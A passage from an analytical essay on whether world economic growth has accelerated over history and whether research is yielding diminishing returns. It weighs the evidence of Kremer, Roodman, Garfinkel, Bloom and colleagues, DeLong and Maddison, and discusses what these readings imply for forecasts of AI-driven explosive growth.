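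The periods in Kremer's table differ greatly in length, so it is reasonable to give the longer ones more weight. When Garfinkel does this, B is significantly above 0 for most of the pre-industrial period. But the result depends mostly on one data point, growth from 10,000 BC to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the industrial revolution. This helps explain why Kremer, whose longer series includes the change from hunting to farming, found a significant relationship in much earlier data.

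Including the industrial revolution does not solve the problem. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows a steady 2 percent a year. The regression would find a B significantly above 0, even though the growth rate changed only once. A positive B for the whole of history therefore shows only that growth is faster than it used to be, which nobody disputes.

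Archaeology offers population estimates that do not rely on the atlas. Researchers count the human remains, pieces of charcoal and other finds they can date to each period, and use the totals to estimate how a region's population changed. Most of the graphs Garfinkel looked at have a large, sudden rise, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, population then stays flat or falls. During the few thousand years around such a rise, population often grew about as fast as it did from AD 1 to 1500, according to the usual estimates for that period. Growth may therefore not have sped up within the farming era.

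Garfinkel read these results off published graphs and did no statistical analysis. He gives about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for this purpose. Christiano trusts them less, since people who take up farming also change what they leave for archaeologists to find. Christiano also argues that random shocks in a continuous model would produce sudden rises too, and he suspects that researchers may date the start of "intensive" farming by looking for the rise itself.

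### The argument for a single industrial transition

Because the figures show so little, Garfinkel gives more weight to what historians know about how people produced things. Before 1800, nearly all the energy in the economy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Coal and oil removed that limit. Systematic research, modern finance and mass education were also rare or absent before then. He remembers from one economic history of China that much of the country's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops and from farming more land. Kremer's model probably overstates how much inventions contributed to such growth.

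The continuous view also doesn't easily explain why industry began in Britain. China was about as advanced as Britain in the early modern period and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet most of the important inventions came from Britain. Countries' growth rates can also differ greatly today for reasons unrelated to size. Garfinkel suggests that South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. If bad institutions can hold one country back that much, perhaps some barrier held every country back before the industrial revolution.

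Christiano is not persuaded that growth jumped only a few times. In a model like Roodman's, random shocks can easily move a takeoff by 500 years, so Britain's lead over China could be luck. He also thinks the many differences between farming and industrial societies make a sudden break less likely, unless something explains why they all changed at once. Growth since 1500, for which the data are best, looks much more like continuous acceleration than a few exponentials joined together.

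Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like that. He attributes much of the surge after 1500 to potatoes and maize from the Americas, which let farmers use land unsuited to wheat or rice. No growth model would predict this windfall. Coal is a weaker part of his case, because he concedes that it mattered little before the nineteenth century, by which time growth had already been rising for 300 years.

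Part of this dispute is about how to weigh the evidence. Christiano expects growth to accelerate after a certain number of doublings, so for him the eleven thousand years before 1500, when the economy doubled only a handful of times, are about a third of the relevant evidence. Someone who expects growth to change at random dates would weight every century equally, and so would see the long, flat farming era as much stronger evidence that growth jumped only a few times.

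Garfinkel leans towards a single industrial transition, which he thinks fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, but he does not conclude that Hanson is right. Of the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he thinks it most likely that growth in each era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling.

### Whether B is above zero

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's review that much of it tests the wrong claim. Garfinkel's definition requires B = 1, but any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Showing that B is less than 1 would prove Kremer wrong about the speed of the acceleration but would not rule out a singularity.

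Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He had first tested B = 1, and he only partly rewrote the review because the archaeological graphs are too crude to distinguish exponential growth from anything less extreme than that. He proposed a fairer test, in which the data would count against continuous acceleration if B before 1700 were significantly below 0.5. By that standard, his regression is nearly inconclusive, because its interval includes 0 and ends at about 0.5, just below Roodman's estimate. He says the regressions hardly affect his views because the data are so bad.

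Roodman also objected that neither Hanson nor Garfinkel specifies how far history can differ from their account before the account counts as wrong. Any curve will fit if the analyst attributes every discrepancy to chance. He knows of no simple equations that produce growth in jumps. Taken literally, Hanson's sum implies that industry already existed 12,000 years ago, as a sector too small to see. Garfinkel points to economic models in which growth takes off once technology or wages reach a threshold, but he doesn't necessarily believe any particular one.

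Roodman and Garfinkel disagree less than they seem to. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 percent.

### What each reading predicts

Holden Karnofsky argues in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. His *A note on historical economic growth* calls the early record a reasonable but ambiguous fit for accelerating growth. If the early record turned out not to show acceleration, he would use Hanson's extrapolation instead of Roodman's. He would keep the theoretical argument that fully automating research and production would cause explosive growth, though with less support from history. He would also still reject the idea that a forecast of transformative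 AI needs exceptional proof because it breaks with a long record of constant growth, since growth has not been constant on either reading.

His last point is the strongest, because it rests only on the uncontested fact that growth is far faster now than it was in 1700. Replacing Roodman's forecast with Hanson's is harder to justify. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, and without a pattern Hanson's method can't predict when the next mode will begin or how fast the economy will grow in it.

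If growth accelerates continuously, a forecaster can extend the past trend, estimate a range of dates for a singularity, and notice when growth falls behind the trend, as it has in recent decades. If growth moves in jumps, forecasting is much harder. Past jumps show that the growth rate can rise more than tenfold and stay there, so decades of steady growth are weak evidence against another jump, but two examples are very little basis for predicting when it would come.

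The growth rate of world output would also give little warning. Hanson's example is a jump to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that first becomes noticeable in 2041, a year he chose only for illustration. In 2040, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value. In 2041, the increase is 6 percent, which would take an economy growing by 3 percent a year to about 3.2 percent. By 2047, output has multiplied by more than it did in the two million years before 2040.

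## The case that research is yielding less

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, growth accelerates because more people, or richer people, do more inventing. Rich countries came close to testing this in the twentieth century, when their number of researchers grew much faster than their populations but economic growth didn't speed up. The economist Charles Jones pointed this out in 1995, and the case for diminishing returns to research still starts from his observation.

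### More researchers, the same growth

Jones was answering a 1990 model by Paul Romer, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. In the idea production function, this means λ = 1 and β = 0. With five times as many researchers, an economy growing by 2 percent a year should then speed up to 10 percent. The number of American scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but output per head kept growing at roughly the same rate. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, notes that growth has held quite steady for more than a century despite massive increases in research.

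This points to a β above 0. In that function, technology grows at the rate δ R^λ A^(−β). If that rate stays constant while R rises, another factor must fall. Technology, A, is rising, so A^(−β) falls only if β is positive.

This conclusion doesn't follow if λ is 0, meaning that extra researchers add nothing, but that is hard to believe. It also doesn't follow if δ has fallen for reasons unrelated to the level of technology, for instance because firms manage research worse or make poorer use of inventions. A falling δ and a positive β look the same in national totals.

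Aggregate figures also can't show what happens within a single field. Some economists answered Jones by arguing that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so research on each product could be as productive as ever even though the total looks worse. Checking this required looking at particular products.

### Computer chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity in several industries, defining it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Goldschlag and Ozimek explain that the effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the average cost of a skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $10 million when a skilled worker costs $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. If wages and spending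 both double, the number stays at 100.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip, percent a year | 35 | 35 |
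| Effective researchers (1971 = 100) | 100 | 1,800 |
| Percentage points of growth per 100 effective researchers | 35 | 1.9 |

The productivity of chip research therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The 18-fold increase in research effort came over more than 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, so each doubling took on average only about 14 percent more effort than the one before.

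Technology grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by about 6.7 percent, so r in the equation is about 5. If λ = 1, β is about 0.2. On these figures, a research force that stayed at its 1971 size would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21, and by then each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly asks why a fixed percentage should be the benchmark.

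Both calculations describe the same β. When λ is 1, each researcher adds δA^(1−β) transistors a year, a percentage gain of δA^(−β). If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more transistors as technology improves, but the percentage gain falls. Percentages are the better unit for judging the prospect of a singularity, because they determine whether doublings get shorter or longer. Bloom and colleagues call their unit a convenient definition, and concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

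Guzey and colleagues have a stronger complaint about how the economists presented the work in a business magazine, where they told readers that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find". The chip figures don't support that claim, because nobody counted ideas in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues also found that American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn and soybean seed rose more than twentyfold over the four decades to 2009.

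Guzey and colleagues point out that these yields rose by about the same amount each year, though Bloom and colleagues measured their growth in percentages. But if the annual gain in bushels stayed the same while research on corn rose twentyfold, each researcher added far fewer bushels, so research productivity fell by this measure too.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the years of life saved when death rates from a disease fell. They found that research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3 for several cancers and heart disease. They used years instead of percentages because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues see this as a serious problem, because economists who always pick the unit in which past progress looks steady will find falling productivity whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever happened to patients.

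They then tried other units. Measured in percentages, medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold. It rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life takes a multiple of the ideas that the previous one took, which they think is more reasonable because the risk of dying climbs steeply with age. The criticism of inconsistent units is fair, but this last calculation gives their case little support. If every extra year of life requires more ideas than the last, then longer lives are getting harder to achieve, and this unit just counts the added difficulty as more ideas instead of lower productivity.

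### The US economy as a whole

Even a perfect set of case studies couldn't show whether research as a whole is yielding less, because new fields may open as old ones are exhausted. Guzey and colleagues imagine someone studying mechanical gears or vacuum tubes a century or two ago, who couldn't have known that transistors would replace them. Nicholas Bloom himself told an interviewer that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Crawford thinks they will, and gives computing and mRNA technology as recent examples.

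Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole American economy. They measured technological progress as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. The economist Robert Solow, who first calculated it in the 1950s, found that output per worker had more than doubled between 1909 and 1949, although capital per worker had risen only about 30 percent. He attributed the growth that didn't come from extra capital to better technology in a broad sense.

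Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold. It halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep output per head growing at a constant rate.

This is close to the ten-year halving time for chips, but the returns are much worse because technology in the whole economy improves so much more slowly than chips do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) puts this work's estimate of r at 0.32, against about 5 for chips. At 0.32, each doubling of the economy's technology takes nearly nine times as much research as the one before.

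The weak point in this case is its reliance on TFP, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. TFP rises when laws improve or when capital moves to better-run firms, and its growth can slow without any shortage of inventions. Guzey and colleagues call it a terrible measure of innovation. It is still the measure closest to what growth forecasters want to know, but its growth could fall for many reasons other than research getting harder.

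Total factor productivity may not grow exponentially. The economist Thomas Philippon, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that it grows by constant amounts, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Philippon argues that exponential trends fit badly because the estimated growth rate keeps changing. A straight line through American TFP needs only one change of slope in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. For earlier centuries he uses British output per head, which starts to grow between 1650 and 1700 and grows faster from about 1830.

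Philippon's finding of constant gains weakens the case for acceleration because it implies a β above 1. β would be 1 if a research force of fixed size had produced those gains, but the research force grew many times over. The changes of slope he found are more encouraging for acceleration, because they resemble Hanson's jumps between growth modes on a smaller scale.

The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to cause another such change, which would raise the percentage growth rate for a time before it declined again. This treats AI as a successor to electricity, which made factories and laboratories more productive. But AI might also add to the number of researchers, which electricity never did.

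### Why research might get harder

Charles Jones calls one possible cause "fishing out". If inventors make the easiest discoveries first, the remaining ones are harder, as fish become harder to catch in a closed pond. Research effort can also be duplicated, since a second team that makes the same discovery adds nothing new.

Crawford describes how chips became harder to improve. When the smallest features were 10 microns wide, engineers could make progress by mechanising manual steps, or by using better optics so that the patterned mask no longer had to touch the chip. Features are now measured in nanometres, so engineers have to print them with extreme ultraviolet light, electrons can tunnel through barriers that ought to stop them, and individual atoms are large enough to spoil an edge. In eighteenth-century textile making, a device as simple as the flying shuttle could multiply a worker's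 output, but few steps are left today that something so simple could improve so much.

Another explanation, from the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles), is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. He calls this the burden of knowledge. *Scientific stagnation* quotes his estimates for Nobel laureates and great inventors. They typically became active in research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by the end. The age at which they were most likely to produce a great achievement rose from about 30 to nearly 40. They did not stay productive to a later age, so their useful careers became shorter.

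Benjamin Jones tested whether researchers start later because they need more training, rather than because people live longer or universities have become slower. He looked at the world wars, which interrupted many young scientists' education. These scientists appear to have made up the lost years afterwards, as they would if the training was necessary. Inventors have also become more specialised. The average team behind a patent grew by more than 10 percent per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents.

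Physics was an exception for a time. The share of Nobel-winning physicists who had done their prize-winning work by the age of 30 rose to a peak of 31 percent in 1923, when quantum mechanics was replacing older theory. Physicists of that time mostly cited recent papers, so knowing the older literature was less of an advantage. By 2000, only 19 percent had done their prize-winning work even by the age of 40. The burden of knowledge can apparently shrink for a while when a new theory replaces a field's old one.

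It matters which cause is stronger. The burden of knowledge exists because every human researcher starts out knowing nothing and has a limited career. Crawford suggests that AI researchers could avoid it, since a copy of a trained system needs no training of its own. Fishing out would affect people and machines alike, and he expects AI to overcome it only by working faster and in larger numbers.

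### Whether firms still get as many ideas for their money

Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth, and infer that if research rises and growth does not, ideas must be getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) built a 45-year record of patenting by all American firms, which let them examine separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth follows from those patents.

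Firms get more patents for each unit of R&D than they used to, and a given percentage increase in R&D raises patenting by at least as much as before. Labour productivity also grows faster at firms whose patents grow faster, and that relationship has stayed fairly steady over the four decades.

The missing growth lies in a decline that remains after accounting for patents. Suppose that firms with growing patent portfolios used to grow by 3 percent a year and other firms by 2 percent, and that the figures are now 2 percent and 1 percent. Patents are worth one percentage point of growth in both periods, but every firm has slowed down. (These numbers are invented.)

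Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause, but Goldschlag, writing with Ozimek, suggests several candidates. Ideas may spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest, which would fit evidence that leading firms are pulling away from their competitors. The labour supply has grown more slowly since the 1970s, and fewer people have started companies. Large firms may also use political connections to hold off rivals. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

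Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because a firm can split one invention into three patents or patent things it would once have kept secret. The steady link between patents and productivity partly eases this concern, since a surge in worthless patents should have weakened it. Some older studies also found the opposite trend. *Scientific stagnation* quotes Benjamin Jones's summary of work from 1984 and 1993, which found patents per R&D worker or R&D dollar falling across countries and in American manufacturing.

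A harder problem is that comparisons between firms can't reveal a loss that affects all firms equally. If the basic discoveries that all firms draw on had become rarer, every firm would slow down, which would look just like the decline that Fort and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence that firms' own research is still productive, but weaker evidence that the economy as a whole isn't running short of ideas.

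If they are right, the aggregate estimates exaggerate how quickly research gets harder. That would help the case for self-improving AI, but not necessarily for explosive growth. As Goldschlag and Ozimek argue, millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom if something other than research is holding firms back.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Citations offer a way to judge ideas without looking at growth. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cites them. The score approaches 1 when later work cites a discovery but not the work it was built on, which suggests that the discovery replaced what came before. It approaches −1 when later work cites both, which suggests that the discovery extended existing knowledge.

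The average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of papers and patents grew enormously, which would mean that each highly disruptive work now takes far more research.

Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that most of the decline comes from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such records are much more common for older papers, which makes older work look more disruptive than it was. Holst and colleagues also found that the plotting software had left these maximum scores out of a graph where readers might have noticed them.

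Park, Leahey and Funk answered that the decline remains statistically significant when they leave out works without references. That supports the direction of the trend but not the size they first reported. The remaining decline may also be due to authors listing more references than they used to. A longer list is more likely to include both a discovery and its predecessors, which lowers the discovery's score even if science hasn't changed. Citation scores therefore add little to the case for diminishing returns, which has better support from data on research spending and growth.

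### How much depends on the unit

Benjamin Jones's separate calculation for the whole American economy helps with the problem of units. Between 1900 and 2000, the number of knowledge-producing workers rose about 19-fold, while income per head rose about sixfold, growing at a steady 1.8 percent a year. Because the growth rate was steady, the absolute amount added to income per head each year also rose about sixfold. The average knowledge-producing worker therefore contributed about a third (6/19) as much to annual growth in 2000 as in 1900 in absolute terms, and about a nineteenth as much in percentage terms.

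His figures and the earlier ones can be set side by side:

| Technology | Percentage gain per researcher | Absolute gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971 to 2014 | Fell 18-fold | Rose 64,197-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969 to 2009 | Fell | Fell |
| Life expectancy | Fell 1.9-fold | Fell 1.2- to 25-fold, depending on the disease |
| US income per head, 1900 to 2000 | Fell 19-fold | Fell about 3-fold |

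Percentage gains per researcher fell in every row, so it is well established that constant growth in these technologies has needed more and more research. Absolute gains per researcher rose only for chips, because chips improved so quickly that β stayed below 1.

The size of β for the whole economy is much less certain. With λ = 1, Benjamin Jones's figures imply a β of about 1.6, Bloom and colleagues estimate about 3, and Roodman estimates about 4. The estimates differ in who counts as a researcher, which years they cover and whether they measure income or TFP. All three attribute the whole shortfall in growth to research, but if Fort and colleagues are right, part of it has other causes.

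## What output per head since the hunter-gatherers shows

Both sides of the debate use estimates of output per head, or average income, which go back to the hunter-gatherers, whereas estimates of β for a whole economy go back only about a century. By most estimates, the average person is now roughly 20 times as rich as a hunter-gatherer, and nearly all of the increase came after 1800. This can be seen as a dramatic acceleration or as a small gain from twelve thousand years of invention.

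### Four doublings of income

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (DeLong, 1998) contains three series for average income since one million BC. Angus Maddison's figures in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) start in AD 1. Both use 1990 international dollars, which correct for inflation and for differences in the cost of living between countries.

| Year | DeLong, unadjusted | DeLong, adjusted for new goods | DeLong, adjusted, flat before 1500 | Maddison |
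|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 344 | 93 | 115 | none |
| AD 1 | 404 | 109 | 115 | 445 |
| 1000 | 494 | 133 | 115 | 436 |
| 1500 | 512 | 138 | 115 | 566 |
| 1800 (Maddison: 1820) | 722 | 195 | 210 | 667 |
| 1950 | 2,138 | 1,622 | 1,622 | 2,111 |
| 2000 (Maddison: 2001) | 6,103 | 6,539 | 6,539 | 6,049 |

(The Maddison column is his world output divided by his world population.)

In DeLong's unadjusted series, income rose about 18-fold in 12,000 years, or just over four doublings. The first doubling took until the late eighteenth century, and the other three took about 200 years. The adjusted series has six doublings, but only one before 1800.

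Maddison's data give a similar number of doublings. If hunter-gatherers lived on about $400 a year, income had not doubled by 1820. Between 1820 and 2020 it rose by 1,271 percent, to nearly 14 times its 1820 level, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). The total is about four and a half doublings.

Population and total output followed a very different path. In DeLong's unadjusted figures, the doublings divide up like this:

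| | 10,000 BC to 1800 | 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Population | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Total output | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Output doubled almost nine times before 1800, but nearly eight of those doublings supported more people at about the same standard of living. Since then, population growth and rising incomes have accounted for about equal shares of the growth in output.

### Where the early figures come from

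Nobody recorded average incomes in 10,000 BC, so DeLong inferred them from Kremer's population figures. He used the modern link between income and population growth, in which each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with another $1,165 of income per head. His method gives an income of about $340 when population hardly grows, and population growth of 0.1 percent a year adds a little over $100.

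DeLong's estimate for 1300, $331, is lower than his estimate for 10,000 BC because Kremer's population figure stays at 360 million throughout the thirteenth century. The low estimate isn't based on evidence of poverty. DeLong's series can't confirm that early economies were Malthusian, since he assumed they were. A later version of his paper, published by Equitable Growth, describes the income estimates as "largely-Malthusian".

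Maddison put income per head in AD 1 at exactly $450 for all of Asia except Japan, then about three-quarters of humanity. Bolt and van Zanden, economic historians who update his data, put subsistence slightly lower, at $350 to $400 a year. They argue that a country can fall below subsistence for a year or two, as in a famine, but not for long periods. So hunter-gatherers can't have lived on much less than $350 a year, but they could have had more, in which case income has risen less than 18-fold since.

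Newer series aren't necessarily an independent check. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) covers AD 1 to 2023, but takes its pre-1820 growth rates from Maddison.

Research on single countries has begun to replace some of the assumptions. Maddison put Chinese income at a constant $600 from 1300 to 1820, but Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams found a fall of about a third during the eighteenth century. Maddison estimated that Western European income tripled between 1000 and 1820, and he rejected the view that Europeans were stuck in Malthusian poverty until they industrialized. Much of the evidence for that view came from the wages of English builders, who were only about 5 percent of the workforce in 1700. Their wages seemed to fall by 60 percent between 1500 and 1800. But lists of people's possessions at death in England, the Netherlands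 and colonial America show that nearly every generation after about 1650 left more and better goods than the last.

### Heights, diets and hours of work

Ancient bones and studies of living hunter-gatherers offer evidence that doesn't depend on dollar estimates. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society", arguing that they could get their food in three to five hours a day. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark used heights, diets and working hours to argue that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. If he is right, even the one doubling of output per head before 1800 did not happen. But the groups Sahlins relied on lived in the twentieth century and may be a poor guide to life before farming.

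Physical evidence of living standards can also differ from estimates of income. Van Zanden estimated that income per head in Java in the 1820s was about a third of the Dutch level, but he found a narrower gap when he compared wages, food, life expectancy and heights. Output per head can rise simply because people work longer, as the historian Jan de Vries argues Europeans did before the industrial revolution. If early farmers worked longer than hunter-gatherers for the same output per head, output per hour fell when farming began.

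### Goods that did not exist in 1800

In his adjusted series, DeLong tries to account for new kinds of goods. The economist William Nordhaus had argued that standard measures ignore these goods and so greatly understate growth. DeLong says he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could buy only things that people already made before 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on newer goods, so the range of goods has grown fourfold. In some growth models, real income is purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods. DeLong therefore multiplied growth since 1800 by four, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

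What We Owe the Future prefers the unadjusted series, arguing that someone who had grown up around 1800 would not miss modern goods as DeLong would, and that people may get used to abundance without living any better. This argument is reasonable for entertainment but weak for medicine, because parents in 1800 suffered when a child died of an infection even though they did not know about antibiotics.

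The adjustment is also one-sided, because it makes no allowance for goods invented between 10,000 BC and 1800, such as iron tools and printed books. The resulting $93 for 10,000 BC is a judgement about how little a modern person would value a hunter-gatherer's choice of goods. It cannot be a real budget, because nobody could have survived on it.

The choice of series matters a lot for the period when growth took off. Between 1500 and 1950, income rose 3.7-fold in Maddison's figures and 4.2-fold in DeLong's unadjusted figures, but about 12-fold or 14-fold in DeLong's adjusted figures. The claim that income rose more than tenfold therefore depends on DeLong's multiplication by four.

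### Acceleration or diminishing returns

The argument for acceleration is that income hardly moved for millennia and then multiplied. In the unadjusted series, it grew by about 0.006 percent a year before 1800 and 1.1 percent a year afterwards, roughly 170 times as fast. But this looks more like a single change than a continuous acceleration. What We Owe the Future finds turning points in population at the start of farming and at the industrial revolution, but in income only at the industrial revolution.

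The argument for diminishing returns uses the same numbers. Since 10,000 BC, population has grown nearly 1,600-fold and the stock of knowledge has grown enormously, yet the average person is only about 18 times as rich. If progress comes from people having ideas, that seems like a poor return on all those people and all that knowledge.

One rough test of both arguments is to divide the number of times income has doubled by the number of times cumulative human effort has doubled. This ratio is similar to r, which uses technology and research instead. If each year of a person's life counts as one unit of effort, DeLong's population figures add up to about 880 billion person-years from one million BC to 10,000 BC, 760 billion more by 1800, and another 430 billion by 2000.

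| | 10,000 BC to 1800 | 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of income per head | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Doublings of cumulative person-years | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Income doublings per doubling of effort | 1.2 | about 9 |

On this count, returns rose steeply instead of diminishing. The 1,600-fold rise in population is a misleading measure of cumulative effort because it compares the number of people alive at two dates, while cumulative effort includes everyone who lived before. Starting the count in 50,000 BC lowers the two ratios to about 0.4 and 5.5, but the second is still much higher than the first.

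However, this counts a year of ploughing and a year of laboratory research as the same amount of effort. Suppose instead, using made-up shares, that one person-year in 10,000 went into invention before 1800 and one in 100 after that. Cumulative inventive effort would then have risen 27-fold since 1800, or nearly five doublings, and the ratio since 1800 would drop from 9 to about 0.65, roughly half the ratio for the period before 1800. The same incomes would then show diminishing returns.

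The true shares are unknown, but the number of people doing research has certainly grown much faster than population, at least in the United States over the last century. The modern part of the record is therefore compatible with diminishing returns, but evidence for them has to come from data on research rather than on income since the Stone Age.

### Why income hides early technology

For the period before 1800, income is also a poor measure of what the effort achieved, because population growth absorbed most of the gains from new technology. Income could also rise without new technology, as it did after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each. According to Our World in Data, England's population fell from 8 million to 4.3 million in the three years after 1348, and incomes rose by about a third.

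Kremer's model can correct for this. If a third of income goes to land, technology is proportional to income per head multiplied by the cube root of population. Between 10,000 BC and 1800, income per head doubled about once and population doubled nearly eight times, so technology doubled about 3.7 times. If we still count every person-year as effort, the ratio for that period rises from 1.2 to about 4.

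The argument for diminishing returns is therefore mistaken about early history, because it depends on counting the extra people against progress. In a Malthusian economy, they were most of what progress produced.

The correction also weakens the argument for acceleration, though not by enough to overturn it. By the same formula, technology grew about 60 times as fast after 1800 as before, compared with 170 times for income. Part of the jump in income happened because population stopped absorbing most of the gains. (The formula leaves out machines and buildings, so it credits their growth to technology and probably overstates the speed-up.)

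The early population and income figures in these calculations may be badly wrong, so the calculations are better for showing how the two arguments work than for measuring returns.

### Unchanged brains and better tools

Some people who doubt that AI would cause a growth explosion make a different argument from the same period. Human brains have hardly changed in the last 20,000 years, and some earlier groups may even have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Yet nearly all of humanity's economic growth has happened in those 20,000 years, so these skeptics conclude that it must have come from better tools and accumulated culture rather than greater individual intelligence. They see intelligence as only one of many limits on progress, and think more intelligent machines would not speed up growth very much.

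The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to culture, because learning from each other lets each generation inherit more know-how than anyone could work out alone. The Tasmanians' loss of bone tools fits his argument well, since they had the same kind of brain as everyone else.

This is good evidence that tools and culture drove growth while brains stayed the same, but it doesn't show that better brains would have made little difference. If a farmer gives a field the same amount of water every year and changes only the fertiliser, fertiliser will explain all the variation in the harvest, but the farmer will learn nothing about what more water would do.

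Yudkowsky looks instead at the period when brains did change. He argues that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder for evolution to find, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. Fairly modest changes to the brain then made farming, science and computers possible.

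Yudkowsky also draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that human brains have stayed the same. People could use the gains from farming and science to make better tools, but not to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms, so he expects its progress to be much faster than humanity's.

The comparison of species is weak evidence about how hard it is to build better AI. Yudkowsky himself calls it "incredibly oversimplified". The length of an interval is a poor guide to how strongly evolution selected for intelligence during it, and a change that is easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. The comparison is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard that was, so its own history may make the process look easier than it usually is.

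Timing is another problem for the claim that better brains brought very large gains. *Homo sapiens* had existed for well over 100,000 years before farming began, and DeLong puts the world's population in 25,000 BC at only 3.3 million. Better brains seem to have helped mainly by letting people accumulate culture, which took a very long time. An AI could skip that wait by starting with everything people have already written down. It is hard to judge from prehistory how much extra intelligence would add to such a large stock of knowledge, because brains were improving then but there was very little knowledge to build on.

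## Why world growth stopped accelerating after 1960

Growth since 1960 is far better measured than growth before 1800, and nobody disputes that it has slowed. World output grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent a year in the 2010s, so its doubling time lengthened from less than 14 years to about 23. The cause is disputed. Machines that invent might speed growth up again if it slowed because the world stopped producing ever more people who could invent things, but they might not if it slowed because the most valuable inventions have already been made.

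### The record since 1960

Growth has been slower still in this decade. The World Bank's *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025) forecast an average of 2.5 percent for the 2020s, the slowest pace of any decade since the 1960s. The bank has since put growth at 2.9 percent in 2025 and forecast 2.5 percent for 2026, according to The Standard's *World Bank cuts global growth outlook*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. Its figures are higher mainly because it weights countries by purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. A pandemic and a war that disrupted energy supplies held growth down in this decade, so 2.5 percent probably understates the underlying trend.

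The slowdown has two parts, one from population and one from output per head:

| Growth, percent a year (rounded) | 1960s | 2010s | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Population | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Output per head | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Slower population growth directly accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in world economic growth. The rest is slower growth in output per head, which needs a separate explanation.

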